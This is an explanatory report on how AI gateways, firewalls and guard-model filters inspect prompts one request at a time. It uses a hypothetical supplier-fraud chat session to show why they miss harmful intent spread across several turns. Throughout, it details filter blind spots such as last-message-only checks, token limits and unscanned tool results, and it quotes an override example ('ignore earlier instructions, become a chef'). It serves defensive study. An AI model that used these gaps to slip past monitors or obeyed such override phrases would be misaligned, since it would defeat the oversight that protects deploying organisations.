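# Why request-by-request security tools cannot judge the intent of an AI conversation

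## Requests, turns, sessions and the tools in front of a model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Organisations that deploy an LLM usually place security software between users and the model. Authentication identifies the account making a request. An AI gateway, a proxy through which the organisation's model traffic passes, handles keys, quotas, routing and logs. An AI firewall inspects prompts and responses and blocks those that match a rule or score above a threshold. It often uses a content filter, which is a classifier that scores text for harmful content or for attempts to override the model's instructions.

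Many of these tools judge one request at a time, where a request is a single call sent to a model. But people use a chat assistant over a series of turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. A session is the whole conversation, including any tool calls the model makes. In TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, warns that many current firewalls "analyze prompts individually" and could therefore struggle with an attacker who manipulates a model gradually over several interactions.

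### A session with two readings

Suppose a company gives its staff a chat assistant that can search the staff directory and the shared calendar. One account sends it six messages in a morning:

1. The user asks which team pays the company's suppliers.
2. The user asks who approves a payment when the head of that team is away.
3. The user asks on which days the head will be away this month, and the assistant looks in the calendar.
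4. The user asks what the company requires before it changes the bank details it holds for a supplier.
5. The user asks for a draft message requesting such a change for one supplier.
6. The user asks for a shorter version which mentions that a payment is due on Friday.

All six messages are ordinary office work. A clerk in her second week might send them while covering for a colleague as a supplier moves to a new bank. Someone who has stolen her password might send them too, because he wants the next payment to land in his own account and is looking for a day when the usual approver is out. This report calls the example the supplier session.

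Intent here means the goal a user pursues over a session, since a single message rarely shows what that goal is. The same words in message 3, for example, could serve either the clerk's goal or the thief's. A user may state the goal, imply it or hide it. Software can't observe the goal directly, so it has to infer it from the wording, the order of the questions, the account and the look-ups. That inference can be wrong even when the tool has the full transcript.

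One way to make the inference manageable is to start from what the user claims to want. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, convert the purpose a user declares at the start of a session into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measure at each turn how far the conversation has moved from that point. They use "intent drift" for a session whose goal shifts from harmless to harmful through small changes of topic. This fits a user who slides from one purpose into another better than it fits the thief in the supplier session, who has one goal throughout, never declares it, and hardly changes the topic. Mishra and colleagues add two other signals, one for sensitive information that accumulates and one for a model that refuses less and less, partly because drift alone does not cover such cases.

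### The path of one message

When the user sends message 5, the application (the chat page and the server behind it) appends it to the transcript it holds and adds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. It then sends all of this to the model, first passing through a gateway if the company runs one. The gateway checks the key and the quota, chooses a destination, and can pass the text to a filter on the way.

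LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for connecting the LiteLLM gateway to Amazon's content filter, describes checks that run before, during or after the model call. Running the check during the call saves time because the model works while the filter scores the prompt, and the gateway holds back the answer until the filter finishes. If the filter blocks the message, the user normally sees an error or a stock sentence. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, which covers calling the same filter through Amazon's own model interface, describes a response containing the organisation's prepared refusal text and a field recording that the guardrail intervened.

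If the filter passes the message, the model generates a reply. For message 3, it would first have generated a call to look up the calendar. The application runs the look-up and sends the result back in another request, so a single turn can involve several requests. The reply then returns through the gateway, which may check it too. By default, LiteLLM withholds a streamed reply until the whole text has passed. A developer who finds that too slow can stream the reply as it is generated and scan it at the end, but by then the user has read it.

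Speed strongly influences these designs. Cloudflare, which runs a large network in front of other companies' websites, sells a firewall for models. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, by Cloudflare engineers Radwan and Deschamps, describes sending each prompt to several detectors at once and allowing each analysis at most two seconds. When time runs out, the firewall uses whichever detections have finished. A long transcript takes longer to score than a short message, so developers have a constant reason to send filters less text.

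Once the reply has passed, the application shows it to the user and appends it to the transcript. Message 6 then goes through the same steps.

### Who keeps the conversation

Many model interfaces are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time, so the request for the sixth user message also contains the previous five and the replies to them. The same guide notes that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since a developer may write them in. A filter that reads this history therefore depends on the application to report the conversation accurately.

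Other interfaces keep the transcript on the provider's server. OpenAI describes each text generation request as independent and stateless, and its older Chat Completions interface leaves the developer to resend the history. Its newer Responses interface accepts the identifier of the previous response instead, and OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Storage is also the default in Google's Interactions API (55 days for paying customers, one day for others), and a developer has to opt out to get stateless behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) have a 2 November entry for message threads, a beta feature that keeps the conversation on the server so that each later request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

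Storing the conversation on the server is convenient, but it hides the earlier turns from a filter at the gateway. If the application resends everything, the filter receives the whole supplier session along with message 6, whereas if the application sends an identifier, the filter receives only message 6 and a reference number. The model still processes the earlier turns (OpenAI bills for them again as input), but they are added after the request has passed the gateway, so a filter there can consider them only if the organisation has kept its own copy. A stateless interface is therefore often better for a gateway filter, even though it sounds worse for judging conversations.

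### View, memory and training

The phrase "request by request" conflates three limits on a security tool. Its view is the text it receives for one verdict, its memory is whatever it carries over from earlier verdicts, and its training determines what it checks for. In practice, a tool can have one of these limits without the others, and fixing one may not fix the others.

How much of a conversation a guardrail checks depends largely on its settings. With Amazon's Converse interface, the guardrail assesses every message in a request by default, but if the developer marks any passage, most of its checks skip everything unmarked. The worked example in the AWS manual marks only the newest message. LiteLLM sends the guardrail the whole history by default. It also has an experimental option to send only the latest message, which it recommends as cheaper, faster and less likely to cause unintended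 blocks on older text. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building LLM agents, offers a similar option to improve performance and reduce cost.

The text a filter receives depends on the route as well as the setting. Amazon's guardrail does not evaluate tool results when it is used through the Converse interface. agentgateway, a gateway that can call the same guardrail service, passes tool results to it by default. In the supplier session, agentgateway would therefore send the calendar entry from message 3 to the guardrail, while Converse would leave it unchecked. Bifrost, another gateway, sends the prompt and the response to Google's Model Armor filter in separate checks, each as a single text field, so the filter scores the response without the prompt.

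A tool can also receive a whole conversation but check only part of it, so knowing what a tool receives is not enough to know what it checks. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report on AI software for the Drupal website system, describes two plugins that received the full chat history but inspected only the last message.

Unlike the other limits, the limit of view is absolute. If a filter receives only message 6, its input is a request to shorten a note about a payment, and no improvement to the classifier can recover the calendar question from it. A stateless filter that receives all six messages can, in principle, judge the conversation, because its input already contains everything a memory would have supplied.

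Memory matters more when a tool sees little of a conversation at once, but that memory is also limited. Cisco's *Multi-turn context* documents a conversation buffer in the DefenseClaw security tool that by default holds ten turns per session for up to 200 sessions and lets a session lapse after 30 minutes. Cisco describes the buffer as support code for multi-turn analysis, with no setting in the inspected configuration for customers to change. If a user resumes a session after lunch, the buffer may well no longer hold the morning's turns.

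A gateway can keep a record of a session without judging the conversation as a whole. LiteLLM has an option that stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of text that has passed the filter in a given session, and keeps it for 24 hours by default. On the next turn, the gateway recognises those pieces and sends the filter only the new text. This session memory reduces what the filter sees, so it can't compare message 6 with message 3 if message 3 has already passed. LiteLLM recommends the full scan for policies that require checking new text together with earlier context.

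Llama Guard 4 is a language model from Meta trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* accepts a conversation of several turns but instructs the model to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the agent. In a six-message conversation, the first five messages may clarify what the sixth refers to and may affect its label, but the template doesn't call for a judgment on whether all six together look like preparation for fraud. A developer can therefore supply the full transcript and still get a verdict on only the last message.

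### Counting hits and false alarms

Security tools have to infer intent, so every tool will sometimes be wrong, and comparing them means counting their different kinds of error. *NEXUS* (2026), a paper on a safety layer for agents that use tools, reports simple counts that isolate the effect of memory unusually well. The test used 120 sessions written for the purpose, of which 95 led up to an unsafe turn and 25 were legitimate work. The system first evaluated each turn independently, then ran again with a session record of the sensitive entities exposed so far, the permissions accumulated, the number of repeated unsafe attempts, and the running cost.

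| *NEXUS*, 120 sessions | No session memory | With session memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 0 | 95 |
| Harmful, missed | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless, flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed | 25 | 25 |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | no flags to judge | 100% |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a tool flags. It was 0 of 95 without memory and 95 of 95 with it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is what an analyst sees when working through a queue of alerts.

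The jump from 0 to 95 is good evidence that missing memory caused the failure, but weaker evidence about performance elsewhere. The stored features match the kinds of misuse in the test fairly closely (accumulated permissions for sessions that escalate privilege, a counter of unsafe attempts for sessions that repeat them), and real users may not follow those patterns. The finding of no false alarms is based on only 25 sessions. By the same statistical method that *NEXUS* applies to its recall, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13 percent.

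That margin matters because precision depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. In the test, the base rate was 79 percent. Suppose it were 1 percent in a real company, and the tool caught every harmful session but its false-positive rate really was 13 percent. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would flag 100 harmful ones and nearly 1,300 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7 percent.

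Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on where the threshold is set. Many classifiers produce a score, and lowering the threshold tends to catch more harmful cases but also flag more harmless ones. The AUC, also written AUROC, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a tool scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Suppose a tool gives two harmful sessions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful session scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

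A detector can rank sessions perfectly without measuring intent. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 sessions that compares gradual attacks with direct ones, every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one. A program that only counted turns would separate the two kinds with an AUC of 1.

They therefore built another test in which all 972 sessions have three user turns, and ran two small guard models on the full transcripts without extra training. Both models had ranked synthetic sessions almost perfectly. On this test, which used attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. Both were given the same text, so the gap must come from the models, most likely from their training. The harmful and harmless sessions came from different collections, though, so even the 0.997 may partly reflect differences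 in subject or style rather than intent.

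## What authentication, gateways and firewalls check

A request has usually passed several older, simpler checks before any classifier scores the meaning of its message. These checks use account details, counts, text patterns and types of data. They could all work as designed and still let through all six messages of the supplier session.

### Credentials and permissions

Authentication checks a credential, such as a password or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each call), against the organisation's records. If the credential is valid, the system links the request to an account. This identifies the account, but not who is using it or what that person wants. The thief in the supplier session has the clerk's password, so his messages arrive under her name.

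Some gateways issue their own keys. In September, Fastly (2026), which delivers websites over its own global network, launched a gateway that gives applications virtual keys to help protect the model provider's real key. Anyone who steals a virtual key can still use it until the company withdraws it.

A permission check allows or refuses a requested action based on the account's role. Vendors are making these rules more specific for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools). Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which a company registers each agent, assigns it to an accountable employee, and grants it permissions only for a specific task and a short time.

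Permissions are probably the most useful of these checks against the thief, because they limit the harm without anyone having to guess his goal. If the clerk's role didn't include access to the finance head's calendar, message 3 would fail no matter who sent it. But the thief has the same role as the clerk, so the company can't block his access to the calendar without blocking hers.

### Limits, routes and logs

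A rate limiter counts the recent requests from an account or a network address. It may also count tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Once the count passes a limit, it rejects or delays further requests. Fastly offers rate limits, budgets and a live view of token spending. Omdia's Turner told TechTarget that AI firewalls also use rate limits to throttle floods of traffic aimed at the model or its server.

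A rate limiter is stateful because it carries a count from one request to the next, but the count contains nothing about what the messages said. Six messages in a morning is far below any limit that would leave the assistant usable. A stateful tool can help judge intent only if it stores something that bears on intent.

Routing chooses where to send a request based on the requested model, the price and each provider's availability. It involves no judgment of the user, but it can affect what others can judge. If one provider fails halfway through the supplier session and the gateway switches to another, the first provider's records stop at message 3.

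Logging neither allows nor blocks a message when it arrives, and its later usefulness depends on what was recorded. Radwan and Deschamps report that Cloudflare's firewall logs the results of its analysis but not the text of the prompt. If no detector fired, an investigator reviewing the supplier session would find six clean results and no messages.

Other products keep more records. Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025) describes a separate tool for companies whose staff use outside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. DLP (data loss prevention) software stops confidential data from leaving an organisation. An optional setting stores the prompts that trigger a policy, and investigators can filter the logs by conversation identifier to reconstruct what led to the match. F5 (2026), another security vendor, has a session feed that shows reviewers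 the tool calls, where a guardrail fired, and what happened before and after.

A person who reads the whole session is better placed to notice the combination of an absent approver, a change of bank details and a Friday deadline. But that person first needs a reason to open the session. Cloudflare's prompt log depends on a policy match, so it doesn't help if all six messages pass. Reviewers can filter F5's feed for concerning activity or unauthorised tools, but the calendar look-up is an authorised tool, so the filter for unauthorised tools wouldn't show it.

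### Signatures and sensitive data

A signature rule is a prewritten pattern that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. Web application firewalls, which stand in front of websites, rely on these rules to find signs of known attacks, such as database commands typed into an input field. Signature rules are fast, and an analyst can see why one fired. They suit attacks in which the form of the text makes it dangerous, but the text in the supplier session has an ordinary form.

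Sensitive data is detected partly in the same way. Cloudflare lets customers run a regular expression, a formal pattern such as "two letters followed by eight digits", on the raw request. This works well for a company's own customer numbers. For names, addresses and other details in ordinary prose, Cloudflare uses a model trained to recognise them. Either method could stop an employee from pasting a customer list into a chatbot.

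The thief pastes nothing of the kind. His fifth message might still match a broader rule, because Cloudflare's DLP tool also sorts prompts by topic, including financial information. The clerk's fifth message would match too, so a company whose finance staff use the assistant every day would soon have to relax such a rule.

Cloudflare groups another set of topics under "Intent": jailbreak attempts (trying to make a model ignore its safety rules), requests for malicious code, and attempts to extract personal information. Each label describes what a user asks for in one prompt, so "intent" here has a narrower meaning than the goal behind a session.

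The same limit applies to the values customers use to build blocking rules. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields*, part of the manual for the firewall that Radwan and Deschamps described under its earlier name, lists fields for the categories of personal data in a prompt, for unsafe topics labelled by a guard model, and for the likelihood of prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions), scored from 1 to 99. Each field describes the prompt in the incoming request. The scan may also cover earlier messages if the application resends them, and Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* explains that detection runs on the entire request body when the firewall doesn't recognise its format. But the output is still a category or a score for that text, so a customer couldn't use these fields to build a rule about a calendar question followed by a request concerning bank details.

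A message may also pass without being inspected. Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy*, a manual for connecting the Zuplo gateway to a firewall from the network company Akamai, describes the failure cases in unusual detail. By default, the gateway refuses requests whose type it can't inspect and returns an error when Akamai's service is unavailable. But if the gateway recognises a request's type and can't parse its body, the request continues without a scan. Rules set only to alert don't block anything. When the model streams its reply, the gateway holds back five events at a time until each batch passes.

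### Why a conversation has no legal sequence

Early network firewalls had a similar problem because they judged each packet separately. Later firewalls largely solved it by tracking the connection each packet belonged to, but a similar approach may not work as well for AI firewalls.

Networks carry data in small units called packets. The earliest firewalls were packet filters, which compared each packet's addresses, protocol and port numbers with a list of rules. The 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* from NIST, the American standards agency, calls these filters stateless and says they "cannot associate multiple requests within a single session to each other". By then, few firewalls on sale did only packet filtering.

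Their successors added stateful inspection. TCP, the protocol that carries email and much of the web, opens a connection with a three-step handshake, transfers data, then closes the connection. A stateful firewall keeps a table of each connection's addresses, ports and current state. If an attacker forges a packet whose header marks it as part of an established connection, a stateless filter may let it in because it has no record to compare it with. A stateful firewall finds no matching connection in its table and can drop the packet. Many firewalls also reject packets whose sequence numbers are out of order.

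This works because the TCP specification defines which packet may follow which. The firewall needs only a few header values and a short list of states, and two engineers with the same log would agree on whether a packet broke the rules. Some application firewalls apply the same idea to commands. NIST gives the example of a command that arrives without the earlier command it depends on. However, many products deviate slightly from the standards, so a strict check also blocks harmless traffic.

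A conversation has no such specification, so any message may follow any other. The clerk could ask about the calendar after the bank details, change the subject, or repeat herself. A table of legal steps wouldn't catch the thief, because every step is legal. A tool that remembers the earlier messages still has no rule for working out what they mean together. That takes judgment, which can be wrong in a way that a look-up in a connection table usually can't.

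UDP, a simpler protocol with no formal opening or closing, is a closer parallel to an AI conversation. Most stateful firewalls can track only the addresses and ports of UDP traffic, and they delete an entry after a fixed time because they can't tell when the exchange has ended. Cisco's DefenseClaw buffer has a half-hour expiry for a similar reason, since no message marks the end of a chat and the software has to infer it from silence.

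Stateful inspection checks whether traffic conforms to a protocol, so network firewalls that use it can't judge purpose either. A thief who logs in with a stolen password over a well-formed connection passes every test.

Tool calls are a partial exception. A tool accepts defined operations in a defined format, and developers can add rules about their order. Fastly sells a check that blocks requests that don't match the published contract for a company's internal services. A company could go further and let a tool change a supplier's bank details only after a recorded approval. If the assistant made the change itself, that rule would stop the thief without anyone having to infer his intent. In the supplier session, though, the assistant only drafts a message. The payments team makes the change later, and the permitted sequence of steps that matters is the company's own procedure for approving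 it.

### Products sold as aware of intent

Several vendors advertise firewalls that take intent into account. In August, Check Point (2026) announced an AI Network Firewall that runs on the firewalls its customers already own. The Hacker News' *The Network Has Become the Control Plane for AI Security* (2026), an article written from Check Point's side, calls the product "intent-aware" and lists prompts, file uploads, calls to services and agent behaviour among what it covers. Help Net Security reports that Cisco uses the same phrase for the monitoring in its access system for agents. A buyer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a product's verdict on message 6 depends on message 3. Fastly makes a more modest claim, saying that its new AI firewall evaluates prompts in the request path and blocks attacks such as prompt injection before they reach the model.

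Cisco makes the most specific claim, stating that its commercial guardrail, AI Defense, classifies "the intent and active direction of each conversation" as well as the content of each message. Cisco tested it in nine languages, on roughly 5,800 to 5,900 conversations in each. The conversations came mostly from two public chat collections, and about 14 percent were attacks. F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.796 in Arabic to 0.860 in Portuguese, and the false-positive rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.8 percent.

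These figures come from the vendor, and the correct answers are based on its own definitions of harm. They are averages over all the conversations in a language, so they don't show how well the product detects harm that is apparent only from several turns together. The outside benchmark Cisco cites, by the firm ML6, used 80,000 Dutch prompts and is even less informative about sessions.

Cisco adds that the false-positive rate would be much lower on real traffic, where attacks are rarer, but rarer attacks alone wouldn't lower it. The rate is the share of harmless conversations that are wrongly flagged, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It would fall only if a company's ordinary chats were easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Rarer attacks would, however, lower precision. If 1 percent of conversations were attacks and all of them were caught, Cisco's range of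 false-positive rates would give a precision of about 15 to 30 percent.

Cisco is much more cautious in the documentation for DefenseClaw, its tool for governing AI coding agents, than in its marketing for AI Defense. It tells writers not to claim that the guardrail has a dedicated multi-turn detector. The guardrail's functions work on whatever content they receive, and the ten-turn conversation buffer is a separate component.

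The buffer has one operation that spans turns. It counts phrases in the stored window that resemble prompt injection and reports whether the count reaches a threshold. This is signature matching applied to several turns together. It could expose someone who keeps retrying the same trick, but it would find no such phrases in the supplier session.

DefenseClaw can also use a language model as a judge, and it caches the verdicts to avoid repeating work. The cache keys each verdict to the content the judge received. If that content is only the latest message, the same message would get the same cached verdict in two sessions that began quite differently.

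### The Generative Application Firewall

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting all these checks, and one for whole conversations, at a single enforcement point between users and a model. Its authors all work for NeuralTrust, which sells products of this kind. Eight outside experts endorse the paper. According to a footnote, they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions. NeuralTrust's announcement (2026) is less careful about this distinction and names the University of Cambridge, Huawei and others when describing the work's collaborators and endorsers.

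The proposal has five layers, although the paper's conclusion counts four and leaves out access.

| Layer | What it checks | What it has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Addresses and volume of traffic | Counts of recent requests |
| Access | Identity, role and permitted tools | Who has logged in, and with what role |
| Syntactic | Format, encoding and embedded code | Little or nothing |
| Semantic | The meaning of a single prompt | Nothing |
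| Context | Meaning and behaviour over a session | The conversation so far |

Only the context layer depends on a history of the conversation. The other entries in the last column follow from what each layer does. Most of the language understanding in current AI firewalls would belong in the semantic layer, which Vendrell Farreny and colleagues limit to attacks that a tool can recognise "from the individual prompt alone". Under their scheme, a firewall with good language understanding can therefore still have no means of judging a session.

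In the supplier session, the network layer would find normal traffic, the access layer a valid account, the syntactic layer well-formed text, and the semantic layer six office questions. The paper assigns the remaining layer, the context layer, several different jobs. Some are counting rules, such as a ceiling on how much sensitive data may leave in one session or a limit on repeated jailbreak attempts. Others examine timing and rhythm to tell people from automated probes. These are the easier jobs because someone can write the rules in advance, but the thief would probably break none of those rules. He is a person typing at normal speed, and he extracts little data and retries nothing.

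The remaining task is to detect harmful meaning that builds up over several turns. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues call the context layer the main difficulty in the architecture, and expect it will often need another LLM or a specialised model to analyse the conversation history and the application's purpose. They don't specify that model, and they report no tests of it or of the whole system. They recommend that organisations measure precision, recall and false-positive rates on both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

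They also define how to measure the delay that the firewall adds:

Δ = p95(*t* with GAF) − p95(*t* baseline)

Here *t* is the time from when the user submits a prompt until the model begins its output, and p95 is the value that 95 percent of requests stay within. If 95 percent of replies begin within 1.1 seconds without the firewall and within 1.4 seconds with it, the added delay is 0.3 seconds. Because the measure stops when the output starts, it leaves out any pauses while the firewall checks a reply in progress, although the paper calls for a context layer that can cut off a reply partway through.

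The paper sets out a rating of one to five stars, one for each layer, with the context layer last. Each rating requires all the layers below it. For a mid-size company's chatbot, the paper suggests starting at two stars, which covers identity and roles, rate limits, basic format checks, and logging. Semantic filters and a monitor for escalation across turns appear only in the path for regulated institutions. A company that stopped at two stars would have a record of the supplier session, but no automatic check of what its messages meant.

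## How content filters judge a message

Content filters are the main tool in the semantic layer of the scheme by Vendrell Farreny and colleagues. A filter runs a short calculation to score text, then blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold. Products differ in the text they score, the kinds of harm they cover and the threshold they use.

### From text to verdict

The filter splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. A neural network adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding words, so "account" ends up with different numbers in "bank account" and "account of the war". The network then uses the adjusted numbers to calculate a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category the filter covers. The filter compares each score with a threshold, and the application allows or blocks the text accordingly.

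In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested DuoGuard, a small open model that gives a separate probability for each of 12 risk categories. They counted a text as unsafe if any of the 12 exceeded 0.5. If a filter of this kind gave message 5 of the supplier session, the draft request to change bank details, a score of 0.3 for financial crime and less for everything else, the message would pass. The 0.3 wouldn't necessarily mean a 30 percent chance of fraud, since a network's scores match real frequencies only if someone has checked and adjusted them.

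Guard models built on LLMs often generate their verdict as text. Llama Guard 4 generates "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The model calculates a probability for "unsafe" before generating its verdict, and a developer can use that probability as a score. A developer who uses only the verdict accepts the threshold that the model's maker set through training.

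Cloud services give customers varying control over this step. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each check. The application sets the threshold and chooses the response, which might be to block the text, retry, or send it to a person. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three confidence levels. "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "low and above" flags anything with a slight indication of one. Google advises against "low and above" for general harm categories because it would block too much harmless content.

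### Moving the threshold

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. A developer has to decide whether to treat controversial texts as safe or unsafe, which works like choosing between two thresholds. Harsh and colleagues tested both options with the 4-billion-parameter version on 43,393 harmful texts and 35,938 harmless ones. The counts below, rounded to the nearest hundred, follow from their published recall and precision.

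| Qwen3Guard 4B | Controversial texts pass | Controversial texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 20,300 | 36,400 |
| Harmful, missed | 23,100 | 7,000 |
| Harmless, flagged | 2,500 | 16,500 |
| Harmless, passed | 33,500 | 19,400 |
| Recall | 46.8% | 84.0% |
| Precision | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 46% |

The stricter rule catches about 16,000 more harmful texts than the lenient one, but it also blocks about 14,000 more harmless ones. Harsh and colleagues consider this a good trade because they treat a missed harm as worse than a false alarm. But more than half of their texts were harmful. If 1 percent of messages were harmful, the stricter rule would flag 84 harmful messages and about 4,550 harmless ones out of every 10,000, while the lenient rule would flag 47 and about 680. Ordinary office messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless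 texts in the test came from a collection made for research on toxic language. Even so, a finance department would soon turn off a filter that blocked close to half its messages.

A classifier can have a high AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, and still miss most attacks at the threshold a company uses. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a third-party repackaging of a Meta classifier, repeats Meta's own results on a private English test. The original Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2 percent of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. The larger version of its successor had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5 percent.

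### Small encoders

An encoder reads text and returns labels or scores instead of generating a reply, so it can be small and fast. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two such models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Meta trained both on a large corpus of known attacks, and each takes a single string and labels it benign or malicious.

A developer could paste a whole transcript into that string, but the input window holds only 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters at Google's estimate of about four characters per token. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This can find an attack hidden deep in a long document, but each verdict covers only one segment. If the supplier session took up several segments, the procedure would not compare the calendar question in one with the payment deadline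 in another.

### Guard models and conversations

Some guard models accept more than one prompt, though critics of request-by-request security sometimes say otherwise. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard both accept earlier turns, and NVIDIA hosts another guard model whose template takes one or more turns and has the model rate both the user's message and the agent's response.

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and a default list of 14 categories, which developers can rewrite. Meta tells them to leave out the agent's reply when judging a user's message, and to include the user's message when judging a reply. The hosting company ModelsLab lists the model's context window as 164,000 tokens in *Meta Llama Guard 4 12B*, which would hold the supplier session many times over.

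Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on data from Llama Guard 3. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the earlier model's data included single-turn and multi-turn exchanges between people and AI systems. Llama Guard 4 has therefore been trained on examples where earlier turns provide context. But because its template is limited to classifying the last message, its training probably included few examples of judging whether a series of acceptable messages serves a harmful goal.

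The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which the model reads the dialogue and classifies the user's latest query or the assistant's response. The Qwen team trained the models on more than 1.19 million samples, about 41 percent of them prompts and 59 percent responses. To create the "controversial" label, the team trained some models to be stricter and others more lenient, had them label data they hadn't trained on, and marked the cases where they disagreed. The label therefore identifies content on which reasonable policies might differ, not sessions whose purpose is unclear. The supplier session could be ambiguous throughout without containing a controversial message.

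A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, scores a reply token by token as the assistant generates it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through. This solves a timing problem within one reply, and the Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy.

Integration software can further limit how much of a conversation a filter receives. Mozilla.ai's manual page *Llama Guard* documents a wrapper, which is code that gives different filters a common interface. This wrapper accepts one user prompt and an optional reply, so an application that uses it in the ordinary way sends no earlier turns, even though the model behind it could read them.

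### Managed cloud services

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud run filters as services, so customers don't have to host a model. Their manuals describe what the filters detect, but give little detail about the training data and don't specify whether the training labels applied to messages or to conversations.

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a filter that detects attacks in user prompts and third-party documents. Microsoft trained and tested the filter in eight languages. An older edition of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters for the prompt and another 10,000 for up to five documents combined. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, a gateway manual, states that the gateway applies the filter to requests but not to model responses.

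AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that, with the InvokeModel interface, the filter checks for prompt attacks only if the developer tags the user's input. The tags separate that input from the system prompt, which could cause false alarms if scanned because a legitimate instruction such as "You are a banking assistant" resembles an attacker's attempt to give the model a new role. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, also from AWS, suggests that developers of conversational applications may want to evaluate only the user's prompt and discard the conversation history.

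Google's documentation is the clearest about its filter's limits. Model Armor judges each prompt and response "independently as a single-turn request" and keeps no conversation history. A mid-2025 version of the overview listed limits of 2,000 tokens for detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks and 10,000 for harmful content. Beyond those limits, detection became less accurate but the service returned no error, so a customer might not have noticed.

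| Filter | Documented input | What one verdict covers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | One string, up to 512 tokens | The string or segment |
| Llama Guard 4 | A chat of one or more turns | The last message from the chosen side |
| Qwen3Guard (generative version) | A dialogue of one or more turns | The latest query or response |
| Azure Prompt Shields | A prompt and up to five documents | The prompt, and each document separately |
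| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Text that the application submits or tags | The submitted or tagged text |
| Google Model Armor | A prompt or a response | That prompt or response |

### Override attempts and harmful requests

A user can try to override a model's instructions without asking for anything harmful. AWS gives the example of a customer who tells a banking assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. An override detector should flag this message, but nothing in it should trigger a harm filter. A user can also make a harmful request without trying to change the model's instructions, for example by asking in plain words how to defraud a supplier.

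Vendors often sell checks for override attempts and checks for harmful content together, though the underlying tools are separate. Prompt Guard 2 and Prompt Shields mainly detect override attempts. Azure scores sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm through a different interface from Prompt Shields. Llama Guard 4's default categories cover kinds of harm, including fraud, but not attempts to override instructions in general. Qwen3Guard combines the two checks by adding a "jailbreak" category, which applies only to user input.

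A filter that is good at recognizing harmful content can be worse at detecting planted instructions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety checks for AI agents, tested Llama Guard 3 on both tasks. The model flagged 85 percent of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9 percent of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged 54 percent and wrongly blocked 10 percent. The AgentDojo test used only 35 injection tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a model trained on categories of harm would be expected to do worse on planted instructions.

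*Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports more extreme results, though it comes from the developer of a competing classifier. On an injection test called PINT, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of about 0.06. Prompt Guard 2 had the opposite problem, flagging 96 percent of the harmless agent tasks in one test. Its false-positive rate in Meta's own evaluation was 1 percent. The difference suggests that a threshold chosen on one kind of text may work badly on another. Meta recommends further training on data from the application.

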